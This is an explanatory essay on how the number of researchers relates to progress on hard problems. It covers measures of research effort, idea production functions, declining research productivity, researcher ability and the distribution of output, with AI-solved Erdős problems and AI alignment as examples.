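# How the number of researchers relates to progress on hard, unsolved technical problems

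## What is being counted: researchers, effort and progress

Some people think a hard technical problem usually stays unsolved because few researchers have worked on it, while others think more researchers would not have solved it, or not much sooner.

Economists have spent decades studying how the number of researchers relates to progress, because in many of their models that number determines how fast living standards rise. The question also divides people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people who would have to check them. One camp points out how few people have ever tried to solve it, and the other replies that nobody yet knows how to use thousands of researchers productively. The answer can reverse depending on how "researchers" and "progress" are measured, though both camps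 talk as if these were plain quantities.

### Measures of effort

The simplest measure is headcount, the number of individuals who do any appreciable research on a problem. It counts a professor who spends one day a week on the problem the same as a laboratory scientist who works on nothing else, and it can count a person with posts at two institutions twice. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook that national statistical offices follow when they survey research, therefore also calls for a measure in full-time equivalents (FTE). FTE is the hours that a person or group actually spent on research in a year, divided by the hours that full-time staff normally work. One person can count for at most one FTE, even if they work overtime. A full-time employee who spends 30% of the year on research counts as 0.3 FTE. Someone on a 40% contract who spends 60% of that time on research, but only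 for half the year, counts as 0.12.

Official figures of this kind sort researchers by country and sector rather than by problem, and they are incomplete. According to the notes to UNESCO's *Goal 9*, which explain a United Nations indicator of researchers per million inhabitants, many developing countries do not survey research regularly and some leave out business. Anyone who wants the number of full-time equivalent (FTE) researchers on a single problem generally has to estimate it.

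FTE is a rate. Added up over time it gives researcher-years, the stock of effort that a problem has absorbed: ten FTE sustained for six years make sixty researcher-years. (The OECD uses "person-years" as another name for FTE, which is a little unfortunate.)

None of these measures accounts for differences in researchers' ability. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) adjust for ability by dividing research spending by the average income of college-educated men, and they call the result the "effective" number of researchers. They reason that if a field hires its best people first, later recruits will earn less, so each will add less to spending and count for less in the total.

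Two invented fields show how much the choice matters. Field A has had 100 professors each spending a fifth of their time on it for three years, at $150,000 per FTE. Field B has had 30 junior researchers working full time for ten years, at $60,000 each. Neither field buys equipment, and the reference wage is $100,000.

| Measure | Field A | Field B | Larger field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 100 | 30 | A |
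| FTE | 20 | 30 | B |
| Researcher-years so far | 60 | 300 | B |
| Effective researchers | 30 | 18 | A |

Which row to use depends on the question. Judging whether a problem has had a fair try requires researcher-years, while a funder deciding whom to hire next year needs FTE and some idea of quality. The wage adjustment assumes that pay reflects research ability, but in some fields the link is weak. A total built from spending also misses unpaid researchers, such as an emeritus professor, whom an FTE total would include. Spending on equipment has the opposite effect and makes the number of researchers look too high. In an OECD essay also called *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy describes an industry that spends $80 million when scientists earn $80,000. Dividing spending by the wage gives 1,000 effective researchers, but if half the money goes on things other than labour, the industry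 employs only 500.

Statisticians devised these measures for people, but AI systems now do some of the research. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on August 1 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by a then unreleased model, Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who left more than a thousand questions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test of five AI models on 68 unsolved questions from that collection, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per model on each question. The best model resolved 3% of them and the rest resolved none. A measure of research spending would include this work, but a count of FTE would not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) first assumes that AI thinking can straightforwardly replace human research effort, then gives reasons why progress would speed up less than that implies. Without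 some way to convert AI work into human research effort, counts of people in mathematics now understate the total effort by an unknown amount.

### Measures of progress

Economists mostly prefer the growth of a technical metric, such as the density of computer chips. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the metric's growth rate divided by research effort:

research productivity = (Ȧ/A) / S

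Here A is the metric, Ȧ is its increase per year and S is the effective number of researchers. Ideas have no natural unit, so Bloom and colleagues define one idea as a constant percentage improvement. They grant that a more accurate title for their paper might be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Clancy uses American corn to show why the choice of measure matters. Between 1980 and 2008 research effort stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. That yearly gain was 1.5% of the yield at the start and 1.0% at the end. The same data therefore show research productivity falling by a third if progress is measured in percentages, and not falling at all if it is measured in bushels. A single metric also misses improvement in other directions, such as the energy efficiency of a chip, and inventions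 that make the metric irrelevant, as the car did with the speed of horses.

The natural measure of progress on a particular unsolved problem is whether someone has solved it. This is what people usually care about, but it ignores partial results, and a tally of solved problems gives a trivial question the same weight as a great one. The tally also depends on what counts as an open problem and what counts as solved. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of mathematics papers that made substantive use of AI, found 717 records of named open problems. Of these, 103 remained open and 93 were only partly resolved. Thirty-six of the 717 concerned problems first proposed in 2026, so people had had little time to work on them.

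Papers and patents are easy to count, but the number of papers mostly follows the number of authors. Clancy reports that papers per author stayed remarkably stable through the twentieth century and have risen slightly since. *Below the Surface* (2026), however, cites a study that adjusted for co-authorship and reports that output per scientist has not risen overall and has mostly declined. A count of papers also cannot show whether the average paper contributes more or less than it used to.

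Patents at least have to pass an examiner, and they can lead to the opposite conclusion from technical metrics. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked American patents to census records covering all private firms with employees. They found that patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017, while research spending tripled and growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. Among publicly traded firms alone, the sample used in much of the earlier work, patents per dollar fell. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that firms patent only some of their ideas, so the finding does not refute Bloom and colleagues outright. But it does show that "ideas are getting harder to find" and "growth is getting harder to find" are separate claims, and that evidence for the second is often presented as evidence for the first.

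The last measure is the turnover of a field's canon, the small set of works that nearly everyone in the field cites. If new works keep displacing old ones among the most cited, the field's central ideas are presumably changing. Of the four measures, this comes closest to tracking ideas themselves, but citations are noisy, and a stable canon could mean either that the field is stuck or that it got its foundations right.

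### Steady improvement and single problems

Most of the data behind these measures concern steady improvement. Chip density and corn yields rise every year, so there is a yearly figure to compare with that year's research effort. There is no such figure for a single unsolved problem.

Erdős posed the unit distance problem in 1946. It asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Mathematicians wrote many papers on it and proved partial results. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved the conjecture. If progress is measured only by whether the problem has been solved, it was zero for eighty years and then jumped to one. Research productivity calculated this way in 2025 would have been zero, with no sign that the problem would be solved a year later.

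The optimists' argument requires every researcher-year to have the same independent chance p of solving a problem. N full-time researchers would then take 1/(pN) years on average, and doubling their number would halve the wait. Real research may not work this way, because people repeat each other's attempts, some steps have to wait for others, and p may be close to zero for every approach anyone has thought of. We cannot tell from a curve of chip density whether research works this way, because the curve only includes improvements that someone found.

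### Average and marginal return

Suppose ten researchers produce fifty useful results a year and an eleventh raises the total to fifty-two. The average return was at first five results per researcher, but the marginal return, the extra progress from one more researcher, is two. Anyone deciding whether to expand a field needs the marginal figure, but most published figures are averages, including the measure of research productivity used by Bloom and colleagues.

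The marginal return to research spending can be much lower than the average return. Fort and colleagues measured patents per dollar, which is an average, and also estimated how a firm's patents changed when it raised its research spending. A 1% rise in spending went with a 0.26% rise in patents in the late 1970s and a 0.48% rise by the 2010s. This percentage, called an elasticity, equals the marginal return divided by the average return. If the spending caused the patents, the last dollar produced about a quarter as many patents as the average dollar at the start of the period and about half as many at the end. Fort and colleagues say their estimates are not causal.

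Average progress per researcher can overstate or understate what an additional researcher contributes. A field with brilliant founders can have a high average even if its newest members add nothing. Work on a single unsolved problem has an average return of zero until someone solves it, even if each additional person raised the odds of a solution.

### Why size and progress go together

Even if larger fields do advance faster, that would not show that size caused the speed, because people move towards problems that look promising. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, which traced fields through 1.5 million preprints, describes them as forming when similar topics attract many scientists at once. Money follows a similar pattern. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) finds that more productive researchers acquire more inputs on average. With AI, the response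 can be very quick. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it first. In all these cases the promise came before the effort, so some of the progress might have happened without the extra effort.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. A famous problem with a prize attached attracts researchers because no one has solved it. Comparing it with an easy problem that two people solved in a month would make it look as if adding researchers hinders progress.

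Researchers may be drawn to problems that already look promising. Showing that they cause progress therefore requires a change in their number that is unrelated to the problem's prospects, such as a grant that one firm won and another narrowly missed. Fort and colleagues cite a few funding studies that use such changes. Their own study follows the same firms over time, which removes fixed differences between firms, but a firm may still spend more in a year when its scientists have a promising lead.

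### Three senses of "open"

People who call a problem open may mean that nobody has solved it, that few people have explored it, or that a newcomer could soon contribute to it. One of these can be true of a problem without the others, as the Erdős problems show.

The unit distance problem was unsolved until May 2026, but it was famous, and a newcomer had to learn decades of partial results before adding to them. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) rejects the idea that all Erdős problems stayed unsolved because nobody had tried them. But it adds that most of the human effort had probably gone into proving the conjecture, which was false. Many researcher-years can therefore go into a conjecture with few people trying to disprove it.

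Other neglected Erdős problems had already been solved. Sawhney and Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), note that Thomas Bloom's online list showed 685 of 1,105 problems as open on October 31, 2025, but that it can be very hard to tell whether someone solved a given problem decades ago in a paper that most mathematicians have forgotten. People have wasted effort on problems that were already solved. The same uncertainty makes success rates unreliable. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, discusses a project that used AI to screen 700 conjectures labelled open and reported 13 successes. The 13 include both new solutions and old ones found in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 were unsolved.

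Work can be easy to enter even when the problem is already solved and well studied. For example, a capable student can fairly quickly start translating a well-known proof into a language that a computer can check, which is useful even though mathematicians settled the theorem long ago.

The distinction matters for the dispute about numbers. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure and only required straightforward modifications of known techniques. "Few people had tried" is a good explanation for those, but a poor one for the unit distance problem and at least two others that AI has solved, which had been the subject of numerous papers. People who call AI alignment unusually open generally mean all three senses, that it is unsolved, that researchers have tried few approaches, and that newcomers can soon contribute, but a small number of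 researchers is evidence only for the second.

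## How much progress an additional researcher brings

Economists have an equation for how researchers produce progress, the idea production function. Its simplest form is

Ȧ/A = α × S

As before, A is the technical metric, Ȧ is its increase per year and S is the number of researchers. The constant α is the fraction by which one researcher raises A in a year. If α is 0.0002, a hundred researchers raise A by 2% a year and two hundred raise it by 4%.

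Many models of economic growth, including an influential one that Paul Romer published in 1990, assume that the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers. This strong assumption requires the two-hundredth researcher to contribute as much as the first, and research to be as productive in its fiftieth year as in its first. It also implies that a government could permanently raise a country's growth rate by enlarging its research workforce once and keeping it at the new size.

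In 1995 Charles Jones pointed out that the American research workforce had grown enormously while the economy's growth rate had not. He proposed a more flexible equation for the number of new ideas per year:

Ȧ = α × S^λ × A^φ

The duplication exponent λ (lambda) measures how much yearly progress rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles yearly progress. If λ = 0.5, doubling them multiplies yearly progress by only 2^0.5, or about 1.41, because people repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, which economists call stepping on toes. If λ = 0, extra researchers add nothing. The exponent is an elasticity, so at λ = 0.5 one more researcher adds half as much as the average one does.

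The knowledge exponent φ (phi) determines how past discoveries affect new ones. Suppose A has doubled and the same number of researchers are working. If φ = 1, they add twice as much each year as before, so the percentage growth is the same. If φ = 0, past work neither helps nor hinders, and they add the same amount as before. If φ = −1, the easy discoveries are gone and they add half as much. Jones's equation reduces to the simple one when both exponents equal 1.

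*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to fit Jones's equation to data, solves the equation for the progress that accumulates over time. The solution implies that a workforce of constant size S reaches any given level of A in a time proportional to 1/S^λ. If a job would have taken 20 years, twice as many researchers would finish it in 10 years when λ = 1 and in about 14 when λ = 0.5. The value of φ affects how long the job would have taken originally, but not the fraction of that time saved by adding researchers.

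### Falling research productivity

If the simple equation holds, research productivity should stay constant at α. Bloom and colleagues tested this by comparing the growth of various metrics with the effective number of researchers, and found that research productivity had fallen for nearly every metric.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which is a growth rate of roughly 35% a year. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, and used patents to estimate how much of the conglomerates' research concerned chips. Between 1971 and 2014 the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold while density kept growing at the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Other reasonable rules for which spending to count give falls of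 between 8-fold and 26-fold. (Intel's spending alone would give a fall of 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of a start-up.)

Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. They looked at the whole economy because research overall could stay as productive as ever if new technologies kept replacing those that had reached their limits. They measured progress by growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not account for. That growth rate fell by less than half while research effort rose 23-fold, so most of the fall in research productivity comes from the extra effort.

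| Series | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | Change in productivity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | −6.8% |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | −5.1% |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | −9.9% |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold | −6.2% |
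| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold | +1.3% |
| Cancer mortality, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | up 14-fold | down 4.8-fold | −5.1% |
| Heart disease mortality, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold | −7.2% |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades | up 3.8-fold | down 9.2-fold | −11.1% |

The medical rows measure effort by the number of published clinical trials and progress by years of life saved. These measures are fairly rough. If all publications count as effort, not just trials, the fall in research productivity for cancer shrinks from 4.8-fold to 1.2-fold. Ideas in a field can also apparently get easier to find before they get harder. Research productivity for cancer rose until the mid-1980s, then dropped from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial to just over one by 2006.

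The evidence from firms covers more of the economy but is less direct. Productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms in the sample, but a firm's sales can change for many reasons unrelated to its research.

### Why chips still look favourable

The 18-fold fall alone makes chips look like a worse place to add researchers than they are, because chips also improved far faster than anything else in the table, and a field that advances quickly uses up its easy finds quickly. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the metric grows. The result, which they call β, is about 0.2 for chips (6.8% divided by 35%) and 3.4 for the US economy (about 5% divided by 1.5%). If λ = 1, β equals 1 − φ, so φ is about 0.8 for chips and −2.4 for the economy as a whole.

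Each doubling of chip density took about 15% more researcher-years than the one before, while each doubling of the economy's total factor productivity would take about ten times as many researcher-years as the one before.

On these values, if the number of chip researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, chips in 2014 would have been about as dense as those the industry actually made in 1991. If λ was really 0.5, with φ adjusted to fit the same growth rates, they would have been about as dense as those made in 1997. Without the added researchers, then, the industry would have been about two decades behind, even though the average researcher achieved less and less. The Economic Innovation Group, a policy institute where one of Fort's co-authors works, similarly concludes that if lower gains per researcher are the main constraint on growth, the right response is to add more researchers, including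 AI ones.

### Is exponential growth a fair test?

Some critics see no reason to expect a fixed number of researchers to produce a constant percentage growth rate. They would accept a constant absolute gain, as in Clancy's corn example, where roughly flat research effort added the same number of bushels every year.

In terms of Jones's exponent φ, the disagreement is over which value to use as the standard. Bloom and colleagues test whether φ = 1, while the critics would accept φ = 0. For chips, φ is 0.8, which is below 1 but well above 0, since a researcher in 2014 added far more transistors to a chip each year than one in 1971. For the US economy, φ is −2.4, which is below both standards.

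Corn also fails both tests if we accept Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort. Research on corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, or 5.3-fold if crop protection research is included, and the yearly gain in bushels did not rise to match. Clancy's measure of effort, which stayed flat, covers American agricultural research in general, so corn supports the critics only if that is the right measure for improvements in a single crop. It probably isn't.

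The medical series also weaken the critics' case, because they already use absolute gains. Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved rather than percentage growth in life expectancy, and research productivity still fell. For new drugs, they counted the number that American regulators approved each year. Between 1970 and 2014, research effort rose 9-fold and approvals per effective researcher fell 5-fold.

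### Do patents tell a different story?

Fort and colleagues object instead that growth is not the same as ideas. In an example from Asterisk, a magazine that covered an earlier version of their study, plant breeders produce a better seed every year, but farmers do not buy it. Yields would stagnate even though the breeders were as inventive as ever.

Fort and colleagues found little evidence that "ideas are getting harder to find" in any of four senses. Both patents per research dollar and the elasticity of patents to research spending rose, which counts against the claim that the average dollar, or an additional one, yields fewer patents. Firms patented less than they used to at the same level of research spending in only two of the 18 versions of the analysis. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also saw sales per worker grow faster, and this link did not weaken, so patents do not appear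 to do less for growth than before. Growth was low after 2002 for reasons unrelated to firms' own patents.

The elasticity is roughly the firm-level equivalent of λ, which describes a whole field. If spending caused the patents, a firm that doubled its research budget got about 1.2 times as many patents in the late 1970s and 1.4 times as many by the 2010s. The value for a whole field could be lower, because a firm's extra patent may cover an invention that a rival would have patented a few months later.

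An invention can be patented without mattering much, so Fort and colleagues also counted citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Both rose relative to research spending, even among publicly traded firms, where the total number of patents fell relative to spending. But Asterisk reports that the stock-market value of the average patent has declined. Either the inventions are less useful or firms have become worse at making money from them.

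Patent counts also depend on the patent office's practices, which change over the decades, and they omit fields such as pure mathematics, where researchers don't patent their theorems.

The findings on patents conflict less with those of Bloom and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest. If φ were 1, patents per dollar should have risen in proportion to the stock of existing patents. Asterisk reports a 50% rise since 1977, but adds that the data are too variable to be sure there was any rise. Research spending tripled over roughly the same period, so the stock of patents almost certainly grew by much more than half. If λ = 1, that would put φ between 0 and 1. Earlier inventions would then help with later ones but, as Bloom and colleagues claimed, not enough for a constant number of researchers to sustain constant percentage growth.

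*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, is harder to reconcile with them. It covers American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and measures productivity instead of patents, so its results do not depend on what a patent is worth. Both the effect of research on a firm's productivity and the marginal return to research rose sharply. The paper attributes slow overall growth to innovations now becoming obsolete faster, because one firm's new idea makes its rivals' technology worthless. If so, a firm's return is a poor guide to what another researcher adds to the industry, since the firm can gain a great deal from an invention that mostly replaces another firm's recent one.

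### Separating λ from φ

In Jones's equation, research productivity can fall because too many people are working at once or because the easy discoveries have already been made. Bloom and colleagues assume that crowding has no effect (λ = 1), so they attribute the whole fall to the lack of easy discoveries. They argue that their wage adjustment already accounts for less able recruits, that economists have not agreed on a value for λ, and that a lower value would change the size of the trend but not its direction.

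For someone deciding whether to hire, the size of λ matters most. If λ = 0.5, an 18-fold rise in chip researchers raises useful effort only 4.2-fold. In that case, chip ideas became about four times harder to find, and crowding caused the rest of the 18-fold fall in progress per researcher.

It would be good to estimate both exponents from data, but researchers and technology usually grow together. When both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which equals the growth rate of the metric divided by the growth rate of research effort. According to Erdil and colleagues, American productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 and research effort by 5.15%, so the ratio is about 0.27. Very different pairs of exponents fit that equally well:

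| λ | φ | Effect of doubling researchers on yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.7 | × 2 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | × 1.41 |
| 0.27 | 0 | × 1.21 |

In the top row, extra researchers are fully effective, but the easy ideas are running out fast. In the bottom row, past discoveries have not made new ones harder to find, and the slowdown comes entirely from crowding. The critics who would settle for φ = 0 would then be right about the economy.

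Growth is never perfectly steady, so we could in principle use the irregularities to distinguish these cases. But the American series for effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974. By Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb, this makes 67 years of data only about as informative as three observations for estimating λ and φ separately.

They also found surprisingly weak evidence that the number of researchers mattered. Their best estimate of λ for the American economy was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, so they could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect. It would be unreasonable to conclude from this that research contributes nothing to productivity, but anyone who thinks a growing research workforce drove American growth has to rely on other evidence.

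Chess software gives cleaner results. Erdil and colleagues compared the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, with the number of tests completed each day on its developers' shared testing platform. They estimated λ at 0.39 and φ at about 0.52, and this time they could reject λ = 0. With that λ, doubling the tests would multiply yearly progress by about 1.3. However, the input is tests, not people, and developers may run more tests when they already have a promising idea. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this possible bias.

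The chess data also show that shortcuts for estimating λ/(1 − φ) can be unreliable. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing gives 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 from the fuller method.

Older estimates vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists several, including a study of OECD countries in which one of the two exponents ranges from 0.02 to 1.19 depending on the model. A meta-analysis cited by Erdil and colleagues found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. This suggests that λ is below 1, but giving it a precise value would be rash.

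### From steady improvement to a single problem

If each of N researchers has a chance p of solving the problem in a given year, the optimists' average wait is 1/(pN) years. This formula ignores duplicated work. Adjusting for duplication as Jones's equation does gives 1/(pN^λ). Halving the wait then takes twice as many researchers if λ = 1, four times as many if λ = 0.5, and nearly six times as many at the chess estimate of 0.39. At 0.27, which is also consistent with the American data, it takes about thirteen times as many.

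This formula helps show how much duplication reduces progress, but chips and corn are poor guides to its inputs for unsolved problems. Engineers could combine thousands of small advances, so one failed attempt made little difference. An unsolved problem may require one particular idea that no existing approach leads to. In that case, p is so low that adding people who use the same approaches will hardly shorten the wait, whatever λ is.

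It is also unclear what φ would mean for such a problem. Partial results may bring a solution closer, as earlier chips did for later ones, or they may all belong to an approach that fails. Most of the effort on the unit distance problem probably went into proving a false conjecture. Someone who measured progress by partial results would still have seen steady improvement, and might have estimated a fairly high φ from it.

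The effect of adding researchers also depends on how quickly they are added. The chip workforce grew by about 7% a year for four decades, which left time to train people and find separate work for them. Bloom and colleagues expect more duplication when research effort doubles within a single year, so λ for a sudden influx of researchers could be well below its long-run value.

For a very small field, the error could go the other way. Ten people who can check and build on each other's work may achieve more than twice as much as five, which would make λ greater than 1. Bloom and colleagues mention earlier work that considers this possibility. The chip data begin when the industry already had many firms and research laboratories, so they don't show how much the first few researchers on a problem gain from having colleagues.

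## Whether the added researchers are as productive as the first

Jones's equation treats all researchers as equally able. But a field may attract the most able people first. If so, average ability falls as the field grows, and progress per researcher falls with it, even if no one duplicates work and ideas get no harder to find.

Suppose ten people start a field and produce five results each per year. Ten less able people join and produce three each, without duplicating anyone's work. Results per researcher drop from five to four. Someone who knew only the totals would see that twice as many researchers produced 1.6 times as much, calculate λ as 0.68 and wrongly attribute the drop to duplication. The distinction matters to a funder because recruiting better people can raise ability but may not reduce duplication.

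Bloom and colleagues estimate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average graduate wage, which they thought would account for less able recruits. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that it doesn't, because the average graduate has become less able too. For example, 100 researchers might earn $100,000 each, for a total of $10 million. Later there are 200, each half as able and paid $50,000, so spending and total ability are unchanged. But if other graduates are also half as able as before, the average graduate wage has fallen to $50,000 as well. Dividing spending by that wage gives 200 effective researchers, the same as the headcount, when the right answer is 100.

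### The estimated fall in ability

Ekerdt and Wu count graduates as researchers if they work in science, engineering or related jobs and say their main activity at work is research or development. By this definition, the number of American researchers rose about six-fold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%.

In their model, people first decide whether to get a degree and then whether to do research. Each person has a general ability that raises their pay in any graduate job, a separate ability for research, and another for other graduate work. People choose the option whose pay and other attractions suit them best. As degrees become more worthwhile, people with less general ability start getting them, and some of these new graduates become researchers.

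Nobody can observe these abilities directly, so Ekerdt and Wu infer them from earnings. If an expanding profession takes in people much less able than its existing members, pay within it should become more unequal. The variance of log earnings, a measure of this inequality, rose among both researchers and other graduates. Ekerdt and Wu also followed people who changed jobs between 2010 and 2015. Those who left research had been earning about 8% less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests people who only just prefer research to other work are less able than the average researcher. Those who moved into research had been earning about 20% more than the graduates who stayed in other work.

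From these data, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 48.9% between 1960 and 2017. In an appendix they updated in July 2026, they extend the period to 2021 and estimate a fall of 52.6%.

Even so, the extra researchers added a lot. If the number of researchers grows sixfold and their average ability halves, their total ability still triples.

Almost all of the fall in average ability comes from the expansion of higher education. Graduates made up about 10% of the labour force in 1960 and 37% in 2017. The share of graduates who went into research shrank from 5.6% to 3.7%, which slightly raised the average because the graduates who no longer chose research tended to be the weaker candidates.

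### Why the effect is transitional

Ekerdt and Wu call this effect transitional because average ability falls only while researchers' share of the labour force is rising, and that share cannot rise forever. Once it levels off, average ability stays low but stops falling, and a growing population can keep supplying more researchers of the same average ability. Duplication and the exhaustion of easy ideas, by contrast, get worse as long as the number of researchers and the stock of knowledge keep growing.

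Separating the two effects changes the estimate of φ, the exponent for how past discoveries affect new ones. In the 2024 version, Ekerdt and Wu consider an economy in which total factor productivity grows by 1.5% a year and the number of researchers by 2.6%. If researchers' ability had stayed constant, φ would be about −0.72. Allowing for the fall in ability raises it to about 0.07, so past discoveries would neither help nor hinder new ones much. (A six-fold rise over 57 years is closer to 3.2% a year than 2.6%. Using the higher rate would lower both values of φ by about 0.4 but not change the gap between them.) The higher φ nearly doubles the long-run growth rate predicted by the growth models they consider. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* concludes, in the abstract on Wu's website, that research productivity, adjusted for ability, has declined by half as much as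 earlier work found.

This should reassure people who worry that ideas are running out, but it is weaker evidence about a single field. The average fell because research as a whole drew on a larger part of the population. A field that grows from 100 people to 1,000 is still a tiny part of the labour force and can recruit from other fields. Its later recruits will probably be less able if the founders were the most able people available, but they could be just as good if the founders were the people who heard about the problem first or could afford to work on it for little money. Some able people will join a field only once it offers salaries and careers, so average ability might rise for a while.

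### Do earnings measure ability?

Ekerdt and Wu's most questionable assumption is that the whole rise in earnings inequality among graduates is due to ability. American pay became more unequal for many reasons, and in their own data, earnings also spread out among workers without degrees, though by less. They acknowledge the assumption and reply that other sources of inequality among graduates could have shrunk, which would make their estimate too low. That is possible, but the estimate is particularly sensitive to these changes in inequality, so misjudging their cause could make it badly wrong.

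Some of their checks rule out simpler explanations. Earnings inequality grew by a similar amount among researchers aged 35 and under, so it didn't grow just because older researchers were still making money from past inventions while younger ones struggled. That would have spread out earnings without any change in ability. Adjusting pay for gender, race and Hispanic origin also made almost no difference to the estimate.

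A harder problem is that pay reflects what employers want. A company may pay an engineer who makes online adverts slightly more effective several times what a university pays someone who proves an important theorem. An exercise in the appendix shows how wrong estimates of ability can be. When Ekerdt and Wu treated every difference between immigrants and American-born workers as a difference in ability, the average immigrant came out at the 95th percentile of American-born workers in research ability, a kind of difference they call extremely implausible.

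Some of the evidence doesn't involve pay. Two long-running American surveys, begun in 1979 and 1997, recorded young people's scores on a military aptitude test and then followed their careers. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower and more varied scores in the second survey than in the first, while the scores of other workers showed no such change. A Danish study that Ekerdt and Wu cite found that the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially after a 2002 reform increased the number of places.

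Ekerdt and Wu also compared inventors by the decade in which they received their first patent, using only patents from the first ten years of each career. After adjusting for the year, the technology and the number of co-inventors, those who started in the 2010s received about 42% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. Low ability is only one possible reason. Later inventors have more to learn before they reach the frontier, so they may be just as able but less prepared. (This is compatible with Fort and colleagues' finding that breakthrough patents rose relative to research spending, since the comparison of inventors removes any trend that affects everyone in the same year.)

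Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that the average American researcher is less able than in 1960. How much less is uncertain.

### How unequal output is

Researchers' average ability might matter little if a small minority of them does most of the work. In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². Under this rule, about 60% of authors write only one paper.

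In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that half of a field's output comes from a number of people equal to the square root of its total contributors, a rule now known as Price's law. Under this rule, 10 people (10%) write half the papers in a field of 100, and 100 people (1%) write half the papers in a field of 10,000.

People often mistakenly conclude from Price's law that output grows only with the logarithm of headcount. The mistake is based on a real calculation. Suppose the most productive person writes C papers, the second writes C/2, the third C/3 and so on. The total for N people is then approximately C × ln N. The top √N people write about C × ln √N, which is half the total, so Price's law holds. If C stays the same, a field that grows from 100 people to 10,000 only doubles its output.

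But C stays the same only if every newcomer is less productive than everyone who came before. This is an extreme version of the claim that the most able people enter first, and Price's law doesn't imply it. The law describes how output is divided among researchers in a field of a given size, and total output can grow at any rate. If the 9,900 newcomers are on average as productive as the first hundred, the field produces a hundred times as much.

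If average output stays the same as a field grows, Price's law, which says that the top √N researchers write half the papers, requires those researchers to write far more each. At an average of five papers each, a field of 100 writes 500 papers, and its top ten write 25 each. A field of 10,000 writes 50,000, so its top hundred would have to write 250 each. A larger field will contain a few more extraordinary people, but it is hard to see why its top hundred should each write ten times as much as the smaller field's top ten. We should therefore expect the top √N to write less than half the papers in large fields. Paul Nicholls tested the law on many sets of authors in *Price's Square Root Law* (1988) and found that, although output is very unequal, the law generally did not hold, because the most prolific √N usually wrote less than half the papers.

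### Could science manage with fewer scientists?

In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole argued that it might be possible to reduce the number of scientists without slowing progress. The title refers to the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who had claimed that experimental science advances largely through the work of mediocre people. The Coles tested this claim by looking at whose work physicists cited. If Ortega were right, important papers should draw heavily on work by obscure physicists. But even minor papers mostly cited a small, eminent group.

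But citations are a poor record of what a paper depends on. In the 1980s, Michael and Barbara MacRoberts compared scientific papers with their reference lists and found that the lists left out most of the earlier work that had visibly influenced the text. Scientists may cite a famous paper and leave out the routine measurements that made it believable. This weakens the Coles' evidence but doesn't show that Ortega was right. Later data support the Coles. In *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (2010), Bornmann and colleagues found that highly cited papers rely on other highly cited papers more than ordinary papers do.

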